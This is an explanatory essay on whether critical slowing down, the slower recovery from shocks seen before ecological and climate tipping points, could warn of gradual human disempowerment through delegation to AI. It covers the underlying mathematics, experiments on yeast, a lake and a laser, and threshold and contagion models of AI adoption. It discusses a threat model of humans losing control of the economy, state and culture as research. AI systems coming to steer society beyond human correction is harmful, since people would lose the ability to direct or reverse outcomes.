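# Can critical slowing down warn of society's delegation to AI?

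## What is delegation to AI, and why might it come with a warning?

Some systems recover more and more slowly from small shocks as they approach collapse. Ecologists and climate scientists look for this pattern, called critical slowing down, in lakes, forests and ocean currents that they suspect are close to it. Measurements can reveal the pattern while everything else still looks normal. A few researchers have begun to ask whether a similar warning could exist before people hand so much work and so many decisions to AI that they no longer steer their societies.

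Delegation to AI means letting AI systems do work or make decisions that people used to handle. In the economy, a firm delegates when it lets AI choose its suppliers. In government, a ministry delegates when an AI system drafts a regulation and officials merely sign it. In culture, a streaming service delegates when it fills a playlist with AI-generated songs.

Human influence is the degree to which people's wants and actions determine what the economy, the state and culture produce. Coffee is on sale in most rich towns because people want it and have wages to pay for it. A government that plans to fire on demonstrators needs police officers willing to do it, and they may refuse. A proverb survives only as long as people repeat it.

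More delegation doesn't necessarily mean less influence. Someone who hires an accountant delegates a good deal but loses almost no influence, since she can question the accounts and find another accountant. Anyone who fears a loss of influence because delegation is growing therefore needs to give a further reason.

### Why delegation could cost people their influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest version of that argument. The title is the paper's term for humans slowly losing influence through many small acts of delegation, without AI seizing power.

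Kulveit and colleagues start by asking why economies, states and cultures, on the whole, produce much of what people want. They see two reasons. People steer these systems on purpose, by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. The systems also run on human labour and thought, so they cannot neglect people too badly without damaging themselves. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence matters more than the deliberate steering, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived in a society without it.

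In the economy, the dependence comes through wages. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and for over a century roughly 60% of output has gone to pay for labour. People spend what they earn from work, and their spending tells producers what to make. If AI does the work instead, by default money no longer goes mainly to workers, and their wants have less influence on what firms produce. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people free to move to harder ones. The paper argues that workers will probably not keep this option, because AI may come to compete across nearly all mental work at once.

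States depend on their citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials. On this account, this dependence helped push governments towards public schooling and wider political rights. The best evidence is the comparison with rentier states, which rely on revenue from oil or similar sources and tend to answer less to their citizens. This evidence is only suggestive, since oil states differ from others in many ways. The comparison may also understate the problem, because even an oil-rich government needs human police, and AI could remove that need too.

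The argument about culture borrows from evolution. Ruinous beliefs have usually been self-limiting, because communities that adopt them tend to fail and the beliefs disappear with them. AI systems that write, select and pass on ideas could keep such beliefs in circulation without those communities.

This outcome can come about without anyone wanting it. A company that insists on human review of every decision may lose to a rival that does not, and governments face the same pressure from other governments. Expectations add to this pressure. Once people believe AI will take over a trade, fewer of them train for it and fewer firms teach it, so the trade needs AI sooner than it otherwise would.

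Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one of the three domains to keep another in check moves the problem elsewhere. If voters taxed AI profits and shared out the proceeds, for instance, citizens would depend on the state for their income while the state no longer depended on them for its revenue. They would then have little to bargain with if the state stopped responding to them. Meanwhile, companies that profit from replacing people can spend the money on lobbying and on shaping public opinion. A loss in one domain thus weakens resistance in the others. This part of the argument matters most for a warning because it describes a change that reinforces itself.

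This need not look like a crisis. Output could grow quickly and people could become richer while their share of economic decisions shrank. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) describes a similar condition, in which people are still numerous and prosperous but have no say in where civilisation goes. In its account, the loss is permanent only if every realistic means of restoring influence has also gone, so people could lose much of their influence and still be able to regain it.

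Each step is plausible, but few are supported by measurements, and the argument has critics. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026) points out that scenarios of this kind assume AI progress continues without interruption while people steadily lose their place in society. Yet people who lose income or standing often resist, through unions, courts and elections. I think most of the rest of the argument depends on how strong that resistance would be and whether it would weaken as delegation proceeds, and both questions are open.

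*Who's in Charge* (2026) suggests that people working alone will lose out to teams of people and AI assistants well before they compete with AI systems acting by themselves. Simple job counts would miss this intermediate stage, because people would still hold every job. Yet human influence would fall if the teams' output departed from what people would otherwise have valued.

Kulveit and colleagues leave open whether the process has a point of no return. They list the thresholds beyond which human influence is critically compromised as a research question, and they call for early-warning indicators of dangerous feedback loops. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises the same question about armed forces and suggests that methods similar to time-series forecasting might detect a loss of control before its worst effects. In *The enrichment paradox*,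 Park, Kim and Han (2026) specifically propose monitoring measures of human skill for critical slowing down.

### What a loaded boat shows about tipping

We can explain the vocabulary with a small fishing boat, which floats upright in calm water and returns to upright after a small wave. Upright is an equilibrium, a state to which a system returns after a small disturbance such as the wave. Buoyancy brings the boat back. As it leans, the hull sinks deeper on the low side, and the water there pushes up harder. *A guide to fishing vessel stability* (2017), a handbook from the Australian Maritime Safety Authority (AMSA), describes this as a lever that turns the boat upright again. A response that works against the change that caused it is called a restoring feedback.

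Now the crew starts stacking its catch on deck. The weight sits high, so the boat's centre of gravity rises and the righting lever shrinks. The load is the driver, an outside condition that changes slowly and moves the equilibrium. Here, it makes the boat sit lower in the water and its upright position less secure. The load can build up over a single trip or over years, and AMSA warns owners about the slow accumulation of stores and equipment.

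From the quay the boat looks much as it did before, but with less force pushing it back upright, it takes longer to roll from one side to the other and return. The British Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *Stability Guidance for Fishing Vessels* (2021) tells skippers that a lengthening roll period means the vessel is becoming less stable. It also warns against the common mistake of taking a slow roll as a sign of a seaworthy boat. The mistake is understandable, because a slow roll is more comfortable.

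If the boat leans far enough, the edge of the deck goes under. Water runs to the low side, and its weight makes the boat lean further, which lets in more water. This is a reinforcing feedback, a response that enlarges the change that caused it. A tipping point is a threshold past which a system's own feedback moves it to a very different state, which for the boat is upside down. With each extra crate on deck, the boat reaches this threshold at a smaller lean, so a smaller wave can capsize it.

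Taking one crate off will not right a capsized boat. In *Times are changing*, van der Bolt (2020) makes the same point about a canoe, which takes more than leaning a bit less to the side to get back up. She adds that the position of such a system changes relatively little until it tips. A record of position alone is therefore a poor guide to danger, and the speed of recovery may be a better one.

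The same terms can at least help us ask questions about delegation. In a hospital that has settled into a division of work between its doctors and an AI system that reads scans, the driver might be the AI's price or capability, and the disturbance might be a week-long outage. Doctors who can still read scans, and patients who insist that doctors read them, provide restoring feedback. Loss of skill through disuse provides reinforcing feedback, because it makes each return to unaided work harder than the last. A boat has a known threshold past which it capsizes, but nobody has yet shown that a hospital, let alone a whole society, has a similar threshold.

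### Where slow recovery has come before collapse

The hope of a warning comes from research outside AI. *Theory of critical slowing down* (Global Tipping Points, 2023) explains that when a climate system approaches a tipping point slowly enough, the feedbacks that restore it gradually weaken, so it recovers more slowly from each short disturbance. Anyone who can measure these recovery times, or find signs of them in a long record, may detect the danger without knowing exactly what causes it.

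Field studies have found the slowing itself. *Vegetation recovery in tidal marshes reveals critical slowing down under increased inundation* uses series of aerial photographs to show that plants in European marshes recover more slowly where flooding puts them under more stress. Transplanting experiments in Europe and North America support the result. In *Evidence for ‘critical slowing down’ in seagrass*, researchers in Mauritania cleared patches of seagrass and waited for them to grow back. Recovery was six times slower high on the shore, where the plants dry out most, than lower down. Both studies compare places under more and less stress, so they show that recovery slows as conditions worsen, but not that a collapse followed.

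Evidence from actual collapses comes from further back in time. Van der Bolt, Rick Hennekam and colleagues studied sediment from the floor of the eastern Mediterranean, whose deep water has repeatedly lost its oxygen. They used the metal molybdenum, which settles into the mud when oxygen runs out, to reconstruct conditions before eight such events. In the two deeper of their three cores, fluctuations grew larger and more persistent well before most of the events, as expected if recovery was slowing. Conditions suited the method unusually well. The driver was a change in the African monsoon that follows slow shifts in the Earth's orbit, and it was gradual compared with the loss of oxygen, which took decades to centuries. The researchers also knew beforehand where in the mud the collapses lay, an advantage that people monitoring a system today don't have.

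The wider record is encouraging. *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems* (Dakos, Boulton and colleagues, 2024) reviewed case studies from many fields and found that most early warnings performed well in the majority of them. The same reservation applies, though, because cases chosen because something tipped, or might have, are less useful for judging how often the same signs appear and nothing happens.

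### Three courses that delegation could take

As AI becomes cheaper and more capable, the forces that bring people back into a task could slowly weaken until delegation reaches a threshold, beyond which it would keep increasing on its own. Recovery from small shocks would take longer and longer as the threshold approached, so a warning would be possible.

Delegation could also increase gradually, with no threshold, as each improvement in AI moves a little more work and a few more decisions away from people. Human influence might end up just as low, but there would be no tipping point to make recovery from disturbances slow down beforehand.

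Society could instead jump because a chance shock, such as a war or a financial crash, pushes it out of an arrangement that was still stable, or because AI changes faster than institutions can adjust. Society might seem to recover normally from small disturbances until shortly before the jump, so observers could get little or no warning.

Writers on gradual loss of control disagree about how it would unfold. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, whose work Kulveit and colleagues discuss, compares society to a frog in slowly heating water. In this account, small harms slowly wear down society's resilience until a chance shock triggers an irreversible collapse. Kulveit and colleagues describe a loss that reinforces itself across domains and becomes effectively irreversible, but much of their account would also fit a long decline with no sudden break.

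What steady recovery times mean depends on which of these is happening. If delegation is moving slowly towards a threshold, they are good news. If it is drifting, recovery times can stay steady even as people lose a large amount of influence, so the level of influence needs to be measured directly, for example through labour's share of output or the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. If the danger is a jump, steady recovery times offer little reassurance. *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (2025) notes that conventional early-warning methods often miss tipping that depends on the speed of change.

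The right response also depends on how the change happens. Before a threshold, acting in time is crucial, because undoing the cause afterwards may not undo the effect. In the model in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026), for example, a temporary period of low prices can leave a population relying on AI even after prices rise again. A smooth drift leaves more room to correct course late, provided that people still have the means to do so. Against a jump, keeping trained people in reserve or slowing adoption would probably help more than a better warning signal.

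## Why does a system slow down before it tips, and what must hold for this to show?

In most systems, nobody can directly measure the restoring feedback that weakens before a tipping point. But people can usually get a record of the system's fluctuations, and simple mathematics shows how they change as the feedback weakens.

### How a weak pull shows in a record

Take the hospital whose doctors share the reading of scans with an AI system, and suppose the AI system reads about 60% of the scans in a normal week. The share goes up when several doctors are ill and down when the software fails. Let x be its distance from 60, in percentage points, and suppose that the share returns faster the further it has strayed:

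dx/dt = −λx

The left side is the speed at which x changes, and the recovery rate λ (lambda) is the strength of the pull back to normal. If λ is 0.5 per week and the share is 10 points too high, the share starts to fall at 5 points a week and slows as it gets closer to normal. A deviation of x₀ shrinks to x₀e^(−λt) after time t. About 37% of it remains after the recovery time, 1/λ, which is two weeks here. Halving λ doubles the recovery time.

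Few real systems follow such a simple rule, but near an equilibrium almost any smooth rule resembles it. On a graph of the rate of change against the state of the system, the curve crosses zero at the equilibrium, and a short enough piece of it around that point looks like a straight line. The slope of that line, with its sign reversed, is λ. This approximation is called linearisation, and it works only for small deviations from the equilibrium.

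Shocks also keep arriving. With a stream of small random ones, the equation becomes

dx = −λx dt + σ dW

Here dx is the change in x over a very short time dt. dW is a random step, as likely to go up as down and independent of earlier steps. σ (sigma) is the strength of the shocks. Physicists call this the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process.

The variance of x is its average squared distance from the equilibrium. Shocks add σ² to the variance per unit of time. The pull removes 2λ times the current variance, because a squared distance shrinks at twice the rate of the distance itself. The variance settles where the gain equals the loss, which gives

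variance = σ²/(2λ)

With a weaker pull, the effects of successive shocks pile up and the swings get wider.

Lag-1 autocorrelation is the correlation between each value in a record and the one before it. If the hospital notes x at intervals of Δ (delta), a fraction e^(−λΔ) of any deviation survives from one reading to the next. The shocks that arrive in between have nothing to do with that deviation, so

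lag-1 autocorrelation = e^(−λΔ)

When λ is large, a deviation has mostly decayed by the next reading, so the autocorrelation is close to 0. As λ approaches 0, each reading becomes more like the last one, and the autocorrelation approaches 1.

Only the variance depends on σ. If the hospital merely had a year of worse software failures, the variance would rise but the autocorrelation would not change. A rise in both is therefore better evidence of slowing down than a rise in the variance alone.

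### The fold in numbers

To see why λ should fall to zero at a tipping point, take the simplest equation that has a suitable one:

dx/dt = μ − x²

Now x is the state of the system itself, and μ (mu) is the driver. While μ is positive, the system has two equilibria, x = √μ and x = −√μ. The first is stable, because the system returns to it after a small push. The second is unstable, because a small push in either direction grows, and it corresponds to the lean beyond which the boat rolls over. As μ falls, the two equilibria approach each other, and they meet and vanish at μ = 0, which is the fold. Beyond it x keeps falling, though a real system would stop at some other equilibrium.

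The slope of μ − x² is −2x, which equals −2√μ at the stable equilibrium, so λ = 2√μ. The rest follows from the formulas above, with readings taken at intervals of Δ = 1.

| Driver μ | Recovery rate λ | Recovery time 1/λ | Variance, in units of σ² | Lag-1 autocorrelation | Distance to the unstable equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.37 | 1 |
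| 0.04 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.67 | 0.4 |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 5 | 2.5 | 0.82 | 0.2 |

As μ falls from 1 to 0.01, the recovery rate falls from 2 to 0.2, the variance rises tenfold, and the autocorrelation rises from about 0.14 to about 0.82. The distance to the unstable equilibrium also shrinks.

Most of the tenfold rise in variance comes in the last tenth of the driver's distance to the fold. The variance has risen by only 41% when the driver is halfway to the fold, and has roughly tripled when it is nine tenths of the way. A warning with a long lead time therefore requires detecting a small change.

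The same slowing occurs in smooth systems generally, not only in this equation. Van Nes and Scheffer (2007) explain in *Technical Explanation of Slowing Down of Recovery Rates* that an equilibrium at the point of losing its stability neither attracts nor repels nearby states, so its recovery rate is zero. Before that point the rate is above zero, so in a smooth system it must decline gradually to zero. They credit the ecologist Wissel with proving this in 1984 for all continuous differential equations. They also warn that slowing down need not mean a jump to another state. For example, it also occurs when a system is about to start oscillating or merely becomes more sensitive to its driver.

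In the fold equation, λ² equals 4μ. If the driver moves at a steady pace, λ² falls in a straight line, and extending that line to zero gives a date for the fold. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, fitted a fold of this kind to sea temperatures from 1870 to 2020. They estimated that the Atlantic currents that carry warm water north will most likely collapse between 2037 and 2109. Their estimate depends on the driver approaching its threshold at a steady pace. Estimating a date for a tipping point in delegation would require a similar assumption about the future price or capability of AI.

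### From a theorem to old climate records

The obvious way to use Wissel's result, disturbing a system and timing its recovery, is impossible for past climates such as that of 34 million years ago. Dakos, Scheffer and colleagues (2008), in *Slowing down as an early warning signal for abrupt climate change*, used natural fluctuations instead. They took eight reconstructed records that end in an abrupt shift, such as the end of a glacial period or the drying of North Africa, and cut each one off before the shift. They subtracted a smooth curve to remove the slow trend, then slid a window half as long as the record along the remainder and computed the lag-1 autocorrelation at each step.

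It rose in all eight records. To test whether this could be chance, the researchers generated 1,000 artificial series for each record by each of three methods, with similar statistical properties but no approaching threshold. Chance was very unlikely to explain the rise in the three most detailed records, which had more than 450 points each. About half of the eight rises could have been chance if taken singly, but the probability of getting all eight by chance was about 0.003. This is good evidence that the climate slowed down before at least some of these shifts, but weaker evidence that someone watching only one of the sparser records would have known a shift was coming.

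A year later, Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues turned the idea into a general programme in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*. They brought together work on climate, fisheries, desert vegetation and epilepsy, where the variance of the brain's electrical activity can rise minutes before a seizure. They argued that such different systems could show the same symptoms because they behave alike near a threshold, whatever they are made of. They recommended the method where there is already some reason to suspect a threshold, not as a substitute for knowing the system.

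### Yeast, a lake and a laser

Old records leave the cause of a collapse uncertain, so the best tests come from systems that researchers pushed towards a threshold themselves.

Dai, Vorselen and colleagues (2012), in *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point*, grew yeast in sucrose. Yeast cells break sucrose down outside themselves, so each cell lives partly on sugar its neighbours have digested, and a sparse population grows more slowly than a moderately dense one. Every day the researchers moved a small fraction of each population into fresh medium, such as one part in 750 at a dilution factor of 750. This dilution acts like a death rate and served as the driver. Dense populations made up the loss by the next day, while those below a critical density eventually died out.

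The team tried eight dilution factors and many starting densities to locate the stable and unstable equilibria, and found the fold at a dilution factor of roughly 1,600. Few other experiments have mapped the threshold instead of inferring it from a model. The researchers then let at least 46 populations settle at a given dilution factor and followed them for five days. Closer to the fold, the standard deviation of the population density more than doubled. The average density fell, so the standard deviation relative to the average more than quadrupled. Fluctuations stayed correlated for more than a week, up from less than two days.

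These numbers agree reasonably well with the formulas, in which the correlation time equals 1/λ and the variance rises in proportion to it. The standard deviation doubled, so the variance rose fourfold, and the correlation time grew at least three and a half times. Skewness, a measure of lopsided fluctuations that some researchers had proposed as a further warning, showed no systematic change.

Some populations also spent a day in salty medium. Those at low dilution factors recovered, and those at higher ones died out. The highest factor in this test was 825, but fluctuations began to grow substantially only at around 1,000. A large enough shock could therefore destroy a population whose fluctuations still looked normal. The experiment is also limited as a model for monitoring because each population stayed at a fixed dilution factor, so the driver never changed during measurement. Fluctuations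 were measured across dozens of copies instead of over a long record.

In the lake experiment reported in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (Carpenter, Cole and colleagues, 2011), the driver did move. Small plankton-eating fish dominated the lake, which held only 39 adult largemouth bass. The researchers added 12 more bass in 2008 and 30 in 2009, and the bass then produced well over a thousand young. Bass eat small fish, small fish eat animal plankton, and animal plankton eat algae, so the change spread down the food web. The researchers compared the lake with a nearby one that bass already dominated.

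Over three summers the team tracked chlorophyll, which indicates how much algae the water holds, and computed the statistics each day from the previous 28 days. During parts of 2009 and early 2010, the variance in the altered lake was far above that in its neighbour. The recovery rate dropped close to zero and the autocorrelation rose close to one. By late summer 2010 the two lakes had similar numbers of small fish and similar levels of plankton and chlorophyll. Carpenter and colleagues conclude that the warning signals appeared more than a year before the change was complete.

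The signals appeared before the transition was complete, but after the food web had begun to reorganise. The experiment did not test whether removing the bass at that stage would have stopped the transition. The researchers also say that they had arranged ideal conditions. Bass numbers rose slowly compared with how quickly the plankton responded, sensors took readings every five minutes, and the second lake showed the effect of the weather alone.

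Marconi, Alfaro-Bittner and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Slowing Down in a Real Physical System*, tested the slowing in a laser, where they could repeat each disturbance many times. A laser stays dark until the power pumped into it passes a threshold, where the dark state becomes unstable and a glowing state takes over. The recovery rate falls to zero there, as it does at a fold, but the light grows from nothing instead of jumping to a distant state. The researchers disturbed the laser by changing the loss of light inside it for a microsecond and timed the pulse that followed. With the pump power held constant, the average response lasted longest at the threshold, as expected.

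The result changed when the experimenters raised the power while measuring. The laser then responded most slowly after it had passed the threshold, too late for a warning. They calculated that the delay would be 1.6%, 3.2% and 6.4% of the threshold power at three speeds, each twice the one before, and the measurements partly agreed. When they lowered the power from above the threshold, the slowing appeared without this delay. The experiment is a serious caution for anyone hoping to monitor delegation, because the warning failed when the power rose too fast, even though the equations were known and the threshold was real.

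### Five conditions for a warning

For slowing down to show in a record, the derivation needs the following to be true.

1. The system has an equilibrium, and that equilibrium loses its stability. Without an equilibrium there is nothing to recover to, and unless λ falls towards zero neither formula predicts a large change. Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013), in *Early warning signals*, collected models in which populations collapse abruptly by another route. In one of them, a population that fluctuates chaotically dies out when predation passes a threshold, and its variance falls beforehand. They also describe a model in which variance and autocorrelation rise although there is no threshold at all, only a smooth response to heavier grazing. For delegation, then, a reason to expect a threshold has to come from somewhere other than the statistics.

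2. The driver moves slowly compared with recovery. The formulas describe fluctuations that have had time to settle at the current value of λ. In the worked example the recovery time at μ = 0.01 is 5. If μ is falling by 0.01 per unit of time, the fold arrives after one unit, long before the system has recovered from a single shock. Since the recovery time grows without limit near a fold, any steadily moving driver eventually becomes too fast, and what matters is how much warning comes before that. A very fast driver may even cause the jump itself, which is rate-induced tipping.

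3. The shocks are small, and their strength stays constant. Linearisation fails for large deviations, and a large shock can carry the system past its unstable equilibrium while the stable one still exists, which is noise-induced tipping. With σ = 0.1, the formula puts the standard deviation at 0.05 when μ is 1 and the unstable equilibrium is 2 away. At μ = 0.01 the standard deviation is 0.16 and the distance only 0.2, so the system would probably have tipped already. Constant strength matters because doubling σ quadruples the variance, exactly as a fall of three quarters in λ would. The shocks must also be independent of one another, since a run of similar shocks raises the autocorrelation even when recovery is as fast as ever.

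4. The record follows something that registers the weakening. A hospital or an economy has many variables, and near a fold the pull typically weakens in only one combination of them. Boettiger and colleagues cite a model of young fish, adult fish and predators in which the signs appeared only in the numbers of young, and only when the shocks struck the young alone. The laser had the same difficulty. An earlier attempt had disturbed the pump power, which below the threshold alters the energy stored in the laser without affecting the light. The stored energy recovers at the same speed however close the threshold is, so that experiment could not have found any slowing. A count of scans could likewise return to normal promptly after every outage while something less visible, such as the doctors' own skill, recovered more and more slowly.

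5. The record is long enough, and steady enough apart from the slowing itself. Variance and autocorrelation are averages, and a good estimate of them takes many separate fluctuations. Near the fold each fluctuation lasts longer, so the same number of weeks contains fewer of them: 100 weeks cover 200 recovery times when λ is 2 per week and only 20 when λ is 0.2. Readings must also come often enough. At one reading every ten weeks, the autocorrelation in that example would rise from practically nothing to just 0.14. Steadiness matters because a trend left in the record makes neighbouring values alike and can pass for slowing down, while a trend removed too thoroughly takes some of the real fluctuations with it. Boulton, Allison and Lenton (2014), in *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse*, give an idea of the scale that a slow system can demand. In their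 climate model the statistics gave up to 250 years' warning that the Atlantic currents would collapse, after about 550 years of monitoring.

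## Can the spread of AI use reinforce itself enough to create two stable states?

AI adoption may reinforce itself, which is one reason to expect a threshold in delegation. A firm whose suppliers, customers and rivals all use AI may have more reason to use it too. If this feedback is strong enough, a low and a high level of use can both be stable under the same conditions, because each firm's incentive to adopt AI depends on how many others already have.

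### How many others does each firm wait for?

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, studied choices whose appeal depends on how many other people make them, such as joining a riot, going on strike or adopting an invention. Each person has a threshold, the share of the group that must act before they do. A firm with a threshold of 30% adopts AI once 30% of the firms in its industry have.

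Let x be the share of firms that use AI now, and F(x) the share of firms whose thresholds are x or lower. Those are the firms that will use it in the next period:

next period's x = F(x)

Adoption stops changing where F(x) = x, so these points are the equilibria.

Granovetter's first example is a crowd of 100 people in which each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before they join. The thresholds run from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 riot. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, only one person riots, because nobody is willing to be the second. The two crowds share 99 of their 100 members and have almost the same average threshold, so a survey of how willing firms are on average to adopt AI could fail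 to show whether adoption will spread.

Chance can have the same effect. Suppose every threshold from 0 to 99% is equally common in a city, and crowds of 100 form at random. Granovetter calculates that 37% of these crowds will contain nobody willing to start a riot, and that in another 14% the riot will stop at one person. Similarly, two trades with the same outlook on AI could by chance end up using it to very different extents.

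A larger population with smoothly varying thresholds behaves more like the systems in the previous section. Near an equilibrium, each period multiplies any small deviation by the slope of F. If the slope is 0.5 and a temporary discount pushes AI use 4 points above equilibrium, it will be 2 points above in the next period and 1 point above in the one after. The slope therefore equals the lag-1 autocorrelation. The recovery rate is λ = −ln(slope), which falls to zero as the slope approaches 1.

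In Granovetter's second example, the thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25%, and their spread is the driver. The results below come from solving his equation for four values of the spread.

| Standard deviation of thresholds | Equilibrium share of adopters | Slope of F (lag-1 autocorrelation) | Recovery time, in periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8% | 0.21 | 0.6 |
| 11 | 1.7% | 0.39 | 1.0 |
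| 12 | 4.0% | 0.72 | 3.1 |
| 12.2 | 5.5% | 0.91 | 10.5 |

Just beyond 12.2, the low equilibrium disappears and adoption jumps to nearly 100%, even though the average threshold hasn't changed. This is a fold, and recovery slows before it, but most of the slowing comes just before the jump, when adoption has risen to only about 6%.

The slope is the number of further adopters that one more adopter brings in directly. If it stays below 1 everywhere, the feedback only magnifies the effects of other causes. With a slope of 0.5, a price cut that wins over 10% of firms by itself ends up winning 20%, because the first 10% bring in another 5%, who bring in 2.5%, and so on. Two stable levels of adoption require a slope above 1 somewhere between them, so finding that firms influence one another is not enough to establish a tipping point.

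The warning also depends on firms giving up AI when others do. In Granovetter's simple riot model, nobody leaves, so the riot can only grow. Similarly, if a firm that has dismissed its translators keeps using AI whatever its neighbours do, a temporary rise in adoption becomes permanent, and there is no recovery whose speed can be measured.

### A lead with nothing to pull it back

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) analyses technologies that improve as more people adopt them. In an earlier version, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), buyers arrive one at a time, choose technology A or B, and keep it. Half of them, the R type, naturally prefer A, and the other half, the S type, prefer B. Their payoffs also depend on n_A and n_B, the numbers of buyers who have already chosen each technology.

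| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R buyers | a_R + r·n_A | b_R + r·n_B |
| S buyers | a_S + s·n_A | b_S + s·n_B |

Here R buyers naturally prefer A, so a_R is larger than b_R, and S buyers naturally prefer B, so b_S is larger than a_S. When r and s are positive, returns are increasing, meaning each sale makes the technology more attractive to the next buyer. S buyers switch to A once A's lead, n_A − n_B, exceeds (b_S − a_S)/s. R buyers switch to B once B's lead exceeds (a_R − b_R)/r. After either switch, every buyer chooses the same technology and its lead grows without end.

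Suppose A is AI translation and B is human translation. Each type of buyer values its preferred option 20 points more than the other, and every earlier buyer of an option adds 1 point to its value. The market locks in once either option leads by 21 buyers, because those who naturally prefer the other option then choose the leader too. Until then, the lead depends on the order in which the two types arrive, and each new buyer is equally likely to raise or lower it by one, even when AI already leads by 10.

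Nothing pulls the lead back to zero, so the recovery rate is zero from the first buyer onwards and cannot fall as lock-in approaches. The autocorrelation of the lead is close to 1 from the start, and its variance across possible histories grows with every sale. These usual statistics would mislead, because both would look the same if r and s were zero and the market could never lock in. The size of the lead is more informative. A lead of 10 gives AI translation a 74% chance of taking the market, according to the standard formula for a random walk between two barriers.

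Buyers in Arthur's model cannot wait or change their minds, and they ignore what later buyers may do. These are strong assumptions for AI services, many of which customers can cancel within a month. If customers can leave, the market may have a feedback that returns it to equilibrium after a disturbance, and the speed of that recovery could be measured.

### AI use as an infection

Equations for epidemics do allow people to leave. In the simplest version, each AI user wins over non-users at a rate β (beta), and users give AI up at a rate γ (gamma). With x as the share of users,

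dx/dt = βx(1 − x) − γx

AI use dies out if β is below γ, and settles at 1 − γ/β if β is above γ. That level rises smoothly from zero as β grows. So contagion alone produces only one stable level for any given β and γ.

A second stable level requires an additional effect, such as people becoming easier to persuade when AI use is already common. *Macro-level reinforcement tunes the transition order of reversible social contagion* (2026) adds this effect to a model of contagion on social networks. Once the reinforcement passes a critical strength, widespread use survives at values of β too low to have started it. A version without the network replaces β with β(1 + αx), where α (alpha) is the strength of the reinforcement. Two stable levels are then possible if α is above 1.

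With α = 3, AI use jumps to two thirds of the population when β reaches γ. This reverses only if β falls below 0.75γ. At β = 0.8γ, AI use is stable at either zero or half the population, with a tipping point at one sixth. A free trial that briefly raised use from zero to a fifth of the population would therefore lead to half the population using AI.

Slowing down would appear before the take-off, because small bursts of use die away at the rate γ − β, which shrinks to zero as the take-off approaches. But many workplaces already have more than a few scattered users. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) found some use of generative AI even in the European occupations least exposed to it. Any threshold that still matters would have to come later, between use that people can easily give up and use that they cannot.

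*Large-Language Models as a Cognitive Virus* (2026), by Ricard Solé, Michael Levin and seven co-authors, models such a threshold. People move between not using language models, using them reversibly, and depending on them persistently. Social transmission, slow recovery and collective reinforcement can together produce a tipping point, beyond which a small increase in adoption sets off a rapid shift towards dependence. Reducing transmission or making it easier to stop using language models can prevent the shift. Envisioning's *Cognitive Virus* (2026), a reference entry on the model, notes that the model's dynamics are illustrative and do not come from data on real users.

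Wang's *Thresholds and traps in AI reliance* applies similar equations to people who turn to AI for emotional support. It also models how trusted human support becomes scarcer as more people rely on AI. This scarcity makes others quicker to adopt AI and slower to give it up.

Wang's first threshold depends on how long the average user keeps attracting others while human support is intact. If casual use lasts 10 months on average, a fifth of casual users become dependent, and dependence lasts 20 months, a user attracts others for an average of 10 + 0.2 × 20 = 14 months. AI use then spreads from a small beginning if each user attracts more than one other person in 14 months. Below that rate, small outbreaks die out, but more slowly as the rate nears the threshold. A stable state of high reliance can already exist below the threshold, and a large enough loss of human support can push the population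 into it. Wang assumes that reliance is contagious but does not estimate how contagious it is.

### Does one firm's use of AI raise the next firm's gain?

In the models, the gain from adopting must grow with the number of adopters. The best-known source of such growth is a network externality, where a product becomes more useful to each user as more people use it (Katz and Shapiro, 1985, *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*). *Path Dependence* gives the example of a track gauge, which is worth more to a railway when more of the connecting lines share it. An AI system that places orders may likewise be worth more if suppliers have systems that can answer it, but one that summarises a firm's own files is just as useful if nobody else has one.

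Critics doubt that this effect is as common as the theory suggests. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that economists have modelled network externalities badly and offered weak evidence for them, and that ownership and contracts can often deal with those that exist. For instance, the owner of an AI platform could pay the first users to join, which would make it easier for society to move out of the state of low use.

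Kulveit and colleagues stress competition as the mechanism, but competition can put a firm under more pressure to adopt AI without increasing its gain from adopting. Suppose a translation agency earns 10 without AI and 14 with it while no rival has it, so it gains 4 by adopting. When its rivals adopt, prices fall. If the agency would then earn 3 without AI and 8 with it, its gain rises to 5, and each adoption encourages the next. If it would instead earn 3 without AI and 5 with it, its gain falls to 2, and adoption doesn't reinforce itself even though the agency feels far more threatened than before.

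The same test applies to countries. An army gains more from adopting AI after its rival does if forces without AI become nearly useless, and less if the two sides' AI cancels out. The argument that countries will race to adopt AI is based on incentives, so the direction and size of this change are assumed rather than measured.

The loss of human alternatives could likewise reinforce the spread of AI use or slow it. When customers move to AI translation, agencies close, and the next customer waits longer for a human translator. In the first years, though, translators short of work may cut their prices, which draws some customers back. Loss of skill through disuse may be another reinforcing feedback.

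The evidence for complementary investment is better. *Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026) found that remote work leads firms to hire more people with generative AI skills. It used instrumental variables, a method that relies on differences in remote work that firms did not choose, and the estimated causal effect was larger than the plain correlation suggested. Within firms, jobs that had moved further towards remote work also became more likely to use generative AI. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) found that larger firms and those with more intangible assets, such as software and know-how, tended to adopt ChatGPT earlier.

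These findings show that a firm's past investment makes AI more attractive to that firm. The investment may also make AI harder to abandon. The findings do not show that one firm's adoption raises another's gain, the effect measured by the slope of F.

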